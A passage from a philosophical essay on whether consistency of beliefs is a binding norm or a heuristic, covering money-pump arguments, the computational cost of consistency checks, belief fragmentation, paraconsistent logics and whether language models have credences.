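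Several people replied that Thornley's title was misleading. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that every theorem has conditions and that a plain English summary will usually leave some of them out. He proved a small theorem showing that an agent that assigns a price to every exchange can avoid being money-pumped only if its preferences are transitive in a certain sense. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that ruling out cycles is far from enough to show that an agent maximises expected utility. They eventually agreed that an agent that already has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had just left the completeness condition unstated.

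The more substantial disagreement was about completeness. One critic found the condition reasonable and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without it. Other participants suggested markets, which Wentworth had used as an example of agents with incomplete preferences. If two traders must both agree to any change, the pair may refuse both to exchange X for Y and to exchange Y for X, even when one option is slightly improved. Another participant thought completeness was the strange assumption, because no real agent can compare every possible pair of outcomes.

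Shah has long argued that even if an advanced system met all four conditions, this would tell us little about its behaviour. His post "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" is listed on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page. If an outcome can be a whole history of the world, we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. We could say that Nora cares most about spending an afternoon exchanging cakes in exactly that order, in which case paying the baker three cents was the best thing she could do. The money pump identifies a mistake only if we already know that she cares about cake and money. We can draw definite conclusions from the theorems if we restrict what the agent cares about in this way, but we need knowledge of the agent to set that restriction.

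Yudkowsky's prediction is more cautious than the argument Thornley attacks. He expects that strong enough optimisation will remove any incoherence that is easy to detect and leads to clearly wasteful behaviour, so people will not be able to predict where a very capable agent will make mistakes. This seems right about a system that repeatedly loses resources in a cycle and is trained to stop losing them. It gives less reason to expect complete preferences, since an agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it turned down. We also can't infer much from it about incoherence that never leads to a loss. If Nora loses a cent at every exchange, she will probably notice and change her preferences about cake, but she could be unable to choose between the egg and the album all her life and lose nothing.

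## How much consistency can a limited reasoner afford?

Nora can find the fault in her preferences about cake with three comparisons, but the work of checking grows quickly with the number of beliefs. A statement can be true or false, so *n* independent statements have 2^n combinations of truth values: 8 for three statements, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. A set of beliefs is consistent if at least one combination makes them all true, and the most direct check is to go through the combinations one by one.

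Comparing beliefs two at a time isn't enough to find every inconsistency, since any two of the cook's three beliefs were consistent. A thousand beliefs contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the only inconsistency might be among forty beliefs taken together.

In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that tests a set of beliefs for consistency by checking every combination of true and false. It checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, and it runs for as long as the universe has existed. Fewer than 150 independent beliefs would still be too many for it to check. On current estimates, light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10^−24 seconds and the universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old. The computer would therefore have checked roughly 8 × 10^40 combinations by now, which is fewer than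 the nearly 9 × 10^40 combinations for a set of 136 statements.

Some methods are faster than checking every combination, but they may not be fast in every case. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that testing the consistency of formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" is a problem of the kind now called NP-complete. If someone proposes a combination that makes all the formulas true, anyone can verify it quickly. But a method that always found such a combination quickly, or quickly showed that none existed, could be adapted to solve quickly every other problem whose solutions are quick to verify, including many in timetabling and route planning. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

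In practice, programs called SAT solvers often settle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. They save work by deriving what must be true or false given what is already settled. Given "she is a great cook", "if she is a great cook, she never overcooks eggs" and "she has overcooked eggs", a solver finds the contradiction in a couple of steps. Adding a hundred unrelated statements about museums to the database multiplies the number of possible combinations of truth values by 2^100, but the solver doesn't have to check them all. It also records which choices led to a dead end so it doesn't repeat them.

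Some problems are still too hard for solvers, including some that look easy. If there are only 30 holes, 31 pigeons obviously cannot each have their own. But most solvers cannot handle this problem when it is written as separate statements about each pigeon and each hole, because their basic form of inference needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Armin Haken proved this exponential growth in 1985. Someone must also write the beliefs as formulas before a solver can check them, and once the formulas contain "all" and "some", no algorithm can determine in every case whether they are consistent.

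A standard can be correct even if nobody can fully meet it, so the difficulty of staying consistent does not prove that inconsistency is rational. But that difficulty does make it odd to describe human reasoning as a slightly careless version of perfect consistency. Cherniak (1983) complained that philosophers almost always idealised memory, and gave W. V. Quine's influential picture of the human belief system as an example. He thought forgetfulness would matter to philosophy, not just to teachers and engineers, once philosophers asked for minimal rather than ideal rationality.

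### Separate maps

A reasoner can check her beliefs for consistency with much less work if she divides them into groups. A hundred independent statements have about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations of truth values, but ten groups of ten have only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 in total. She can then check each group thoroughly, but she won't detect conflicts between groups.

David Lewis, who refused to debate the law of non-contradiction, thought that his own beliefs had been divided in this way. In *Logic for Equivocators*, he recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, while the third put them at most 20 degrees apart.

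Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments came into play in different situations. One contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He counted a statement as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment. The first fragment implied that the railway ran closer to east-west than to north-south, and the second implied the opposite. No fragment implied both, so he never believed the two together, and the contradiction did not commit him to believing everything.

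Lewis was inclined to think that ordinary classical logic holds inside each fragment. An inference from a single premise is then always safe, because it cannot mix fragments, but an inference from two premises may combine fragments and reach a conclusion that none of them supports. Chunk and permeate treats the early calculus in much the same way, except that it lets chosen results pass from one fragment to another. When Lewis finally put his three beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest, which meant that each of his fragments, though consistent, had been wrong about the street by about 45 degrees.

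Keeping fragments apart can also limit the damage from errors that cause no inconsistency, as Lewis notes in passing. Suppose a woman misreads the map at a railway station. She may then give other passengers bad directions, but she will still find her way on foot if she navigates by landmarks and never consults her picture of the railway. If she combined everything she believed into one map, the mistake could distort all of it. But keeping the two apart also prevents corrections. Her walks could have shown her that her picture of the railway was wrong, but only if she had compared it with what she saw.

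Sometimes the boundary keeps out ordinary information. Johnston describes an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo in which a man called Jack remembers that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2H when someone asks who she is, but has no idea when someone asks who lives in apartment 2H. Saying simply that he believes she lives there, or that he doesn't, would be misleading. Elga and Rayo conclude that a full description of his beliefs must say which questions or situations bring each one to mind.

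Aaron Norby objects that fragmentation explains very little. We normally predict what people will do from what they believe. If Lewis has two conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street, we also need to know which of them is active. Psychologists usually separate the beliefs in use at different times by subject matter, but Lewis's fragments are about the same street. Norby thinks a defender of fragmentation can then say only that active beliefs affect behaviour and inactive ones do not, which restates the puzzle. Johnston agrees that this is a gap but doubts that it refutes the theory, since research on memory might fill it, as Cherniak suggested.

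Johnston's own objection is that people sometimes need two conflicting fragments at once. She imagines Joseph, who is considering an expensive bet with a friend that he will not smoke for a month. Like the woman resolving for the fourth time to give up smoking, he has reason to believe both that he will smoke and that he won't. If he used only one fragment, he would ignore either his track record or his control over what he does. To merge the fragments, he would have to drop one of the beliefs and perhaps change the way of thinking that produced it. Johnston concludes that he should keep both beliefs and weigh them together.

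She therefore keeps the idea of separate bodies of belief but makes the boundaries between them less strict. She assigns each body to a mode of reasoning, such as predicting someone's behaviour from past evidence or deciding what to do. Joseph should be consistent within a mode but need not be across modes that follow different rules. The drawback is that he has no general permission to apply classical logic to all his beliefs together, and Johnston doubts that any general rule could replace that permission.

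The bet shows that strict fragmentation would be a bad policy for Joseph, but it doesn't show that he needs two contradictory beliefs. He could treat both his record and his resolution as evidence, estimate his chance of success at, say, 70%, and compare that with the odds. Johnston doubts that such an estimate would be the right response to Joseph's evidence or would help him decide. That may be true of many decisions about quitting, but a probability is most useful for decisions like a bet.

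### Do whales have hair?

Norby's objection would be somewhat weaker if psychologists could predict which beliefs people will fail to connect. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tried to do this by changing the order of three questions. They recruited 549 US adults and kept the 500 who passed an attention check. Each person answered one of four sets of questions. One set was whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair.

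Half of the design presented the questions in that order, so that people committed themselves about whales before anything reminded them of the general fact. The other half reversed the order. In the first order 20.5% gave inconsistent answers, against 8% in the reversed order. Everyone could choose "I don't know", which discouraged guessing, and the researchers never classed a set containing that answer as inconsistent. (This was generous, since someone who says that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair ought to know whether whales have hair.)

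The participants then saw all three of their answers together and could change them. In the first order 23% did so, compared with 10.7% in the reversed order, and people with inconsistent answers were much more likely to revise than people with consistent ones. Of the 83 people who made changes, about 70% changed an answer responsible for an inconsistency. The participants had apparently never considered the facts together. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes, because few had any personal stake in whether whales have hair.

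People can give inconsistent answers without having inconsistent beliefs. Someone may say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks are ducks, and that male ducks do not lay eggs, because she took the first question to be about species of duck. In a second study, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 274 people one ambiguous set like this and one set like the one about whales. They asked those who revised an answer whether they now thought it had been wrong or now understood the question differently. They concluded that misreadings do not account for the inconsistencies they had found.

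The difference between the two orders is harder to interpret. Someone with no opinion about whether whales have hair could infer that they do after saying that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair. The reversed order may therefore have given some people a new belief instead of reminding them of an old one. This does not explain the inconsistent answers in the first order, although some of them may have been quick impressions that barely count as beliefs.

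Sommer and Lombrozo think the results count against explaining inconsistency by fragmentation, because all three questions concern the same animals and so the relevant knowledge is not scattered over different topics. They think we should expect inconsistency by default, since nobody can check everything. On their view, consistency needs explaining, and people achieve it among the beliefs that come to mind together. A defender of fragmentation could answer that "Do whales have hair?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" call up different fragments, much as Jack's two questions do. But if every question can have its own fragment, the theory adds little to the point about which beliefs come to mind together.

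Being wrong about whether whales have hair may never harm a person. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that people who break rules of consistency, such as the transitivity of preferences, end up worse off, and found little. This undermines the idea that the money pump describes an everyday danger. It does not rule out harms that are hard to trace, such as a doctor prescribing the wrong drug because they never compared two records.

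### An ideal for finite minds

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an online exchange, discusses what limited computing power means for probability theory. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, took the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory as his standard of good reasoning. Goertzel replied that the mathematical arguments for this standard, including de Finetti's Dutch books and the physicist Richard Cox's axioms, rest on assumptions that no real mind satisfies.

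Goertzel's example was Cox's requirement that different routes to the same conclusion must give the same estimate. Suppose Nora wants the probability that it will rain and her party will be cancelled. She thinks rain is 60% likely and that, if it rains, there is a 50% chance the party will be cancelled, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But she also thinks cancellation is 40% likely and that, if the party is cancelled, there is a 90% chance of rain, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. To meet Cox's requirement, she must change at least one of these estimates. With ten events, there would be 3,628,800 orders in which she could calculate the probability that all of them happen, and every order would have to give the same answer. Goertzel thought that only a mind with unlimited computing power could achieve this in general, and concluded that such arguments are irrelevant to real intelligences except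 as inspiration.

Muehlhauser answered that probability theory is "an ideal that can be approximated by finite beings". He thought science works better than faith because it approximates that ideal more closely. Goertzel then asked how anyone knew that approximating the ideal was the best policy. He said there are no theorems about the best way to reason under uncertainty when resources are very scarce, so trusting the rules of probability under those conditions is an act of faith. Muehlhauser conceded that no machine would use the full theory in practice, because it is not computable. He had meant only that it is provably optimal, with qualifications, for a reasoner with unlimited computation.

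They were closer in practice than this suggests. Goertzel's design for a general AI, OpenCog, includes a probabilistic reasoning engine alongside other methods, and he objected only to treating probability theory as uniquely important.

Goertzel was wrong to call the ideal irrelevant. Nora cannot satisfy Cox's requirement about everything, but she can discover with two multiplications that her estimates of 0.30 and 0.36 cannot both be right. Goertzel's second point is that a reasoner who cannot achieve every part of an ideal should not necessarily achieve as many parts as she can. This is harder to answer, because some ways of becoming less incoherent make a person's credences less accurate.

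### The best available credences

Daoust argues in *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* that the best state available to an imperfect person may be incoherent. In one example, Anna knows that the objective probability of some statement, say that it will rain tomorrow, is 0.6. She ought to have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but she cannot bring her credence in rain below 0.8. She has full control over her credence in no rain. The table uses the Brier penalty, in which lower scores are better.

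| Credence in rain, in no rain | Coherent? | Available to Anna? | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | yes | no | 0.48 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | yes | no | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.4 | no | yes | 0.52 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | yes | yes | 0.56 |

The incoherent pair of 0.8 and 0.4 has the lowest expected penalty of any credences Anna can have. To be coherent, she would have to lower her credence in no rain to 0.2, and then both numbers would be wrong instead of one. Joyce's theorem correctly implies that some coherent pair, such as 0.7 and 0.3, is more accurate than hers whatever the weather, but this does not help her because she cannot adopt that pair.

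The conclusion does not depend on measuring accuracy. Someone who thinks people should simply follow their evidence can say that Anna does so for one of her two credences, which is better than doing so for neither.

Daoust uses the case against Worsnip, who thinks people should treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when they deliberate. If Anna did that, she would never consider her best option. Worsnip also describes an incoherent combination as one that people are disposed to give up once they are fully aware of it. Anna does not fit this account, because she knows exactly what her credences are and has no inclination to change the second one. A defender of Worsnip could say that the requirement to have coherent credences applies only to people who can choose and revise them. Daoust replies that this would change the subject, because the requirements philosophers have been debating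 include no condition about what a person can do.

Worsnip's defenders might also say that Anna still has an obligation to be coherent, but that her interest in accuracy outweighs it. Daoust admits he cannot refute this but finds it unlikely. A person who rightly breaks a promise usually feels uneasy about it, whereas Anna has nothing to regret, since coherence would only have made her credences worse. Daoust compares her to a man who ought to visit his grandmother on Sunday and phone ahead to say he is coming. If the man knows he is too lazy to go, he should not phone. The call is worth making only if he visits, and Daoust thinks coherence may likewise be worth having only together with a proper response to the evidence.

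A feeling of unease is weak evidence about obligations, but there is a better reason to think Anna would gain nothing by becoming coherent. A clash between two credences is usually a reason to look for an error. Anna has already found the error and cannot correct it, so she could become coherent only by changing her other credence to fit the mistaken one.

Few people are in her position, because someone whose credences clash usually does not know which of them is wrong. Daoust avoids this difficulty in another version of the argument, where Anna chooses between two ways of forming opinions, one more accurate on average and the other more coherent. He cites work by David Thorstad on methods of judgement that ignore small differences. For example, a manager might rank job candidates by test score but prefer the more experienced candidate when two scores are less than five points apart.

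| Candidate | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 5 |
| Ben | 104 | 3 |
| Cal | 108 | 1 |

The manager ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Cal because of their experience, but Cal above Ana because he scored eight points more. Her judgements form a circle, like Nora's preferences about cake. Another manager, who always goes by the higher score and uses experience only to break ties, will never produce such a circle. But if differences of a few points are mostly chance and experience is a good guide to job performance, the first manager will judge most pairs of candidates more accurately.

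## What would it mean to use consistency only as a heuristic?

The manager who ranks her candidates in a circle tolerates it because it hardly interferes with her goal of picking the better candidate. Using consistency only as a heuristic means taking this attitude in general, and removing an inconsistency only when doing so serves some further goal, such as having true beliefs or acting successfully. The reasoner still compares the gain *b* with the effort *c*, but *b* now includes only what the removal contributes to her goal, so it can be zero or negative. Dropping one of her 301 beliefs would lower the historian's expected score even if it took no effort, so her *b* is negative.

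If consistency is *only* a heuristic, nobody has a reason to seek it beyond its usefulness as a rule of thumb. Suppose a man remembers the front door of his childhood home as entirely green and also as entirely blue, and exactly one of these memories is right. He could forget one at random without any effort. If a true belief scores +1 and a false one −1, his total is 0 now and would still be 0 on average afterwards. On the heuristic view, he therefore has no reason to forget either memory, whereas someone who thinks consistency is a norm would say he has at least a slight reason to forget one.

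A heuristic should also save effort. If the reasoner had to compare *b* and *c* for every conflict, the comparison could easily take longer than the repair. She would do better to fix easy conflicts immediately and stop to think only about those that look hard to repair.

### Pruning and warning

Goertzel calls consistency a "pruning heuristic". Once a mind has chosen X over not-X, it can discard every possibility that includes not-X. Settling 1,000 yes-or-no questions leaves one combination of answers out of 2^1000. A mind that may also answer "both" has many more combinations to track. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations of yes and no, but 59,049 if "both" is also allowed.

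Pruning helps most where capacity is smallest. Goertzel borrows William James's distinction between the focus of consciousness and its fringe, the half-noticed thoughts at the edge of attention. He speculates that the focus tends to be consistent because its capacity is small, while the fringe can hold many conflicting thoughts at once. This fits Sommer and Lombrozo's view that people achieve consistency among the beliefs that come to mind together.

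Ruling out an option saves a person the same effort whichever option she rules out. A detective who decides that a suspect was in Leeds on Tuesday can drop every lead that assumes he was in London, and she saves just as much time even if he was in London. The time saved gives her a reason to settle the question eventually, but no reason to choose Leeds over London.

Looking for inconsistencies also helps the detective find errors. If one witness saw the suspect in Leeds at noon and another saw him in London at noon, she knows before checking anything that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Roos (1992), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, treats premises as assumptions that stand until someone derives a contradiction from them. One premise must then go, and a separate ranking of their reliability determines which. She can't get that ranking from the contradiction,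 so she would have to find out how good each witness's eyesight is. Batens (2002), in *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs*, makes a similar point about scientific theories. Logic can be used to locate inconsistencies in a theory, but finding a justified replacement also takes new observations, or more conceptual analysis if the theory is mathematical.

These two benefits can conflict. Settling the matter quickly leaves fewer possibilities to consider, but finding the error requires keeping both beliefs in mind until it's clear what went wrong. In *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, an essay on the blog Minding Our Way, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares warns against settling too quickly. In one of his examples, someone asks Carol how long a homeless person should go to prison for stealing $10,000 from a middle-class family, and she says five years. When asked next about a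 banker who steals $10 million, she is inclined to say about ten years, but she remembers her first answer and says life.

Carol's answers now fit together better, but she hasn't asked whether five years was too harsh or why ten seemed right. Soares calls this "false consistency". He recommends treating the conflict as a red flag and considering both sides, as if chairing a negotiation between them. He thinks it is fine for Carol to stay inconsistent until she has had time to do that.

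### A procedure

We can combine these points into a procedure with four steps:

1. Notice the conflict and keep a record of which beliefs are involved.
2. Keep those beliefs out of other inferences, and reason as usual with the rest.
3. Estimate what could go wrong if the conflict stays, and what it would take to find the error.
4. Repair the conflict, postpone the repair, or ignore it.

Suppose the doctor with two records about penicillin follows these steps. She notices that the records conflict and marks both as disputed. She can still use the patient's weight to calculate doses, but she won't give him penicillin while she is in doubt, because an allergic reaction could kill him.

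Next she estimates how much resolving the conflict would help the patient. Suppose the two records are equally credible, and penicillin would cure the infection a day sooner than the other drug. There is an even chance that the patient is not allergic and can take penicillin, so resolving the conflict saves half a day of illness on average. If an allergy test would delay treatment by an hour, she should order it. If it would delay treatment by a whole day, she should prescribe the other drug now and leave a warning in the file for whoever next considers penicillin. If the records disagreed only about the patient's previous address, she could probably ignore the conflict.

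Johnston sorts inconsistencies in a similar way, but she also considers how they arose. Some, like those in her beliefs about welding, are not worth resolving, and others need resolving by some deadline. Many are mistakes. If she infers that Amber is in her office and then gets a message from Amber in the library, she should correct her belief at once. She would keep an inconsistency only when the beliefs come from different modes of reasoning and it is unclear which one to give up, as with Joseph's record of smoking and his resolution to stop. Even then, he may need to settle on one belief temporarily to decide about the bet.

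Johnston also thinks the occasion matters. If a friend gives her an inconsistent argument while trying to convince her of something, she may fairly object, but the objection may be out of place if he is only thinking aloud.

Software engineers use procedures like this on large projects. Hunter and Nuseibeh (1995), in *Managing Inconsistent Specifications*, hold that an inconsistency calls for some action, but not necessarily its removal. Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo, in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, studied specifications for several NASA projects, including control software for the International Space Station. In one document of about 300 pages, a flowchart no longer matched the text it was meant to illustrate. A typical review of such a document raised several hundred issues, and fixing them all would have been too expensive. The developers left the flowchart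 unchanged, since it was still useful as an overview, and added a note to follow the text wherever the two disagreed. The note served the same purpose as Roos's ranking of premises.

Nuseibeh and colleagues had assumed that developers would eventually remove every inconsistency, but found that some never get fixed. They argue that ignoring an inconsistency can be safe only after someone has found it and assessed the risk. Their cases show that experienced engineers work this way. But the researchers did not compare these projects with projects where engineers fixed every inconsistency, so we can't tell how much the policy saved.

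### Consistency as the default

Logicians have developed formal systems that keep a contradiction from affecting other inferences. Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP) does this by giving up disjunctive syllogism, the step from "p or q" and "not p" to q. It gives up this step even when nothing suggests that p is both true and false. In 1991 Priest proposed minimally inconsistent LP, which allows more inferences because it ignores any assignment of truth values that is more inconsistent than the premises require.

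Let p be "the keys are in the coat" and q be "the keys are in the car". A woman believes "p or q", and after searching the coat she also believes not-p. If a sentence can be true, false, or both, five assignments of these values to p and q make each of her beliefs acceptable, meaning true or both true and false.

| p | q | Statements that are "both" | Used for "p or q" and not-p? | Used once p is added? |
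|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | none | yes | no |
| false | both | q | no | no |
| both | true | p | no | yes |
| both | both | p and q | no | no |
| both | false | p | no | yes |

With the original premises, only the first assignment contains no "both", so the system disregards the other four. That assignment makes q true, so q follows, and she can look in the car.

Now suppose her husband says that he has just felt the keys in the coat, and she adds p to her premises. Then p and not-p are both acceptable only if p has the value "both", which rules out the two assignments that make p false. The assignment that also makes q "both" is ruled out because it is needlessly inconsistent. Of the two that remain, one makes q true and the other makes it false, so q no longer follows and she must withdraw it.

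Minimally inconsistent LP is what logicians call non-monotonic, because adding a premise can make a valid argument invalid, which never happens in classical logic. As long as the premises are consistent, the system has exactly the same consequences as classical logic, so the woman loses no inferences until she meets a contradiction. Priest also proved, with some restrictions for arguments involving "all" and "some", that premises imply everything in this system only if they already do in the Logic of Paradox.

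Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, replies that a logic should do more than avoid this total collapse, since minimally inconsistent LP can still lead from true premises to an untrue conclusion. Suppose we know that either a certain sentence is both true and false or Priest is a scrambled egg, but we don't know which. This premise does not force us to accept a contradiction, so minimally inconsistent LP lets us conclude that Priest is a scrambled egg. If the true claim is actually the one about the sentence, our conclusion is untrue.

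Priest accepts that his system can take us from true premises to a false conclusion, and he compares it to induction, which can do the same. Beall has a good objection to using the system as a universal logic, but the objection is less of a problem if consistency is a heuristic, because people expect heuristics to fail occasionally.

Batens's adaptive logics use the same idea but show how it works one step at a time. Each line of a proof has a list of the contradictions that the reasoner assumes do not occur. If she later finds that she can no longer rule one of them out, she marks every line that depended on its absence and stops treating those lines as proved. One of Batens's examples fits the doctor's file, if it contains these five statements:

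- The patient is allergic to penicillin.
- The patient is not allergic to penicillin.
- The patient is diabetic.
- Either the patient is not allergic to penicillin or he needs a warning wristband.
- Either the patient is not diabetic or he needs a special diet.

The doctor can infer that the patient needs a special diet, because nothing in the file conflicts with his being diabetic. She can't infer that he needs a wristband, because the statement that he isn't allergic is enough to make "either he is not allergic or he needs a wristband" true. A sensible doctor would give him one anyway, since it costs almost nothing and could save his life. The logic stops the contradiction from spreading but doesn't account for what is at stake, so she still needs the third step of the procedure.

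Sometimes a reasoner has to withdraw a conclusion without learning anything new. This example adapts five premises from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A visitor to a museum sees cars turning away from the car park, so it must be either closed or full. A sign says it is not closed, so she infers that it is full. Then she combines three things she already knew: today is a public holiday, the museum shuts on public holidays, and the car park closes whenever the museum is shut. These imply that the car park is closed, which contradicts the sign.

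In the adaptive logic, her premises imply that at least one of three statements is both true and false, but not which one. The statements are that it is a holiday, that the museum is shut, and that the car park is closed. Under what Batens calls the Reliability strategy, she makes no inference that depends on any of the three being free of contradiction, so she withdraws her conclusion that the car park is full.

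A historical case described by Joke Meheus (2003) suggests that scientists sometimes reason selectively in this way. Working from inconsistent information, the physicist Rudolf Clausius rejected one proof by contradiction and accepted a similar one. Meheus thinks he had purely logical grounds for doing so.

These logics are stricter than the heuristic. A reasoner who uses them gives up consistency only where her premises make that unavoidable, never because restoring it would take too long. They also don't support parity, since they treat contradiction as the exception.

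### Judging the results

Knowing when to rely on a heuristic requires finding out how well it works, and this seems to require consistency. Suppose the hospital's managers review their policy of postponing repairs to its records and conclude both that the policy harmed patients and that it did not. They would have no better idea than before whether to continue it. If they treated consistency in the review as just another useful heuristic, they would need a further review to show that it was useful.

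A defender of the heuristic view can answer that the managers need consistency only in a small area. They can count the patients harmed, and somebody else can check the count next year, even if the rest of the hospital's files are full of contradictions. As Resnik suggested for logic, one part can stay fixed while another changes. Adaptive logics also have a fixed part, the lower limit logic, which contains the rules that a reasoner never suspends, whatever contradictions she meets. These rules are themselves paraconsistent, so a reasoner can keep them fixed without demanding consistency.

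This answer shows that no particular beliefs need permanent protection from inconsistency. But whenever the managers judge a policy, they must take "it harmed patients" to rule out "it did not harm patients". They can't use results to decide whether to do this, because nothing counts as a result until they do. So even if consistency is only a heuristic for most of a person's beliefs, it cannot be one for all of them at once.

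### Excuses

If people may set consistency aside when it doesn't help, they could use that permission to excuse almost any error. Suppose Carlos believes both that he will fail his driving test and that he will pass. He could say that he needs the time for practice, not for sorting out his beliefs. On the heuristic view, this excuse works only if it is true. If he is about to pay for a rental car for the day after the test, the conflict could cost him money, and he should resolve it.

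This reply is correct but not very reassuring, because the person who wants the excuse also estimates what is at stake. Carlos finds the thought of failing painful, so he will probably underestimate how much the conflict matters. One remedy is to set conditions in advance. Nuseibeh and colleagues recommend flagging the parts of a specification affected by a postponed conflict and reconsidering decisions to ignore conflicts as the project goes on. Someone who knows she tends to make excuses might adopt the stricter rule of repairing every conflict she finds in matters that affect other people. She would occasionally waste effort, but if the rule prevented enough bad excuses, it would serve her goals better than judging each case separately.

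A strict demand for consistency doesn't prevent bad excuses either, since Carol made her answers fit without asking whether either was right.

### Standards and procedures

The four-step procedure could work well even if consistency is more than a heuristic. A standard determines which results are correct, while a procedure is what someone does to achieve them, and a person can do badly by aiming directly at the correct standard. For example, many utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but advise people to keep their promises instead of calculating the effects of every act.

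Many of the cases for the heuristic are therefore compatible with consistency being the correct standard. NASA's developers would presumably have accepted a correction to the flowchart, and Johnston a correction to her beliefs about welding, if it had taken no effort. Soares combines the two ideas, since he encourages people to treat inconsistencies as bugs but does not think they must fix every bug immediately.

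Batens makes a similar distinction within logic. The conclusions that finally follow from a set of premises do not depend on how far anyone has got with the proof, and those someone has derived so far are a fallible estimate of them. He gives a procedure that always determines whether a conclusion finally follows in simple arguments. No general method can do this once premises contain "all" and "some", so the reasoner must decide on practical grounds whether to continue the proof or rely on what she has derived.

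The same distinction also limits the critics' arguments, because coherence might still be the correct standard even if Kolodny is right that nobody has shown that a habit of being coherent is useful.

To tell whether consistency is a standard or only a heuristic, we need cases where a person could remove an inconsistency without effort but has no reason to. The historian is one such case, because dropping a claim at random would make her less accurate. A defender of the standard can reply that she would delete the false claims at once if someone identified them, so she still wants her book to be consistent.

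But the historian can explain those corrections by saying that she wants her book to be true. If no contradictions are true, a book containing only truths is consistent, so she doesn't need consistency as a separate aim. The man with two memories of a front door is a better test, because forgetting one at random would make his beliefs consistent without making them more accurate on average. Someone who thinks he should still forget one must explain what he would gain.

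## How consistent are language models, and do these norms apply to them?

The man with two memories of a front door clearly has beliefs, so we can ask whether they ought to be consistent. Before asking the same about a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, we have to ask whether it has beliefs at all. Developers train such a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its ability to answer questions about penicillin doesn't show that it has beliefs, because people can also learn about penicillin from a medical dictionary, which nobody thinks has beliefs.

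Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish two meanings of "rational". In the thin sense, a machine is rational if it behaves intelligently, meaning it does what it is supposed to do. In the richer sense, its behaviour must come from internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and we can judge whether those states fit together. A machine that was rational only in the thin sense would be arational in the richer sense, like a toaster, and could not have irrational beliefs.

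### When a model might have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a state a belief. They answer that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who imagines she is the head chef of a French restaurant has done nothing wrong if she isn't, but if she believes it, her belief is defective.

If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states are supposed to help with prediction, not to be true. A false picture of the world that predicted the text better would be an improvement. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs. But developers usually train chatbots further by having people rate their answers and adjusting the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, the internal states are also supposed to be true, and may then count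 as beliefs. Giving the model a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text selected for being true.

They apply the same reasoning to consistency. Unlike the world people learn from, the text a model learns from contains many contradictions, so a model that only has to match its text has no reason to be consistent. Once it aims at truth, inconsistent beliefs are a defect because they cannot all be true. Joyce's theorem about accuracy then applies to its credences as it does to a person's.

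The argument about credences is the stronger of the two. The historian who makes 300 claims and admits in her preface that some are wrong also aims at truth, and she does better by keeping all these beliefs even though they cannot all be true. A model that gives a million answers might likewise do well to stand by each one while accepting that some are wrong. Aiming at truth still counts against believing both p and not-p.

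When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is also hard to tell whether it has failed to be rational or has accurately reproduced contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers can separate these explanations only by training models from scratch on text whose consistency they control. They report that in a companion experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They take this as a sign that rational norms affect the model, but a model that merely copied its text would produce the same result.

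### From tokens to credences

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences apply to whole statements. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with the Minimal Assent Connection. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get *A*. We do the same for replies that dissent to get *D*. The model's credence in p is then *A*/(*A* + *D*).

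Suppose we ask the model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "indeed" 0.1 and "no" 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The definition doesn't guarantee coherence, because we calculate the model's credence that Canberra is *not* the capital separately, by asking it that question. If the result were 0.4, the two credences would sum to 1.15 instead of 1, and the model would have the same fault as Nora.

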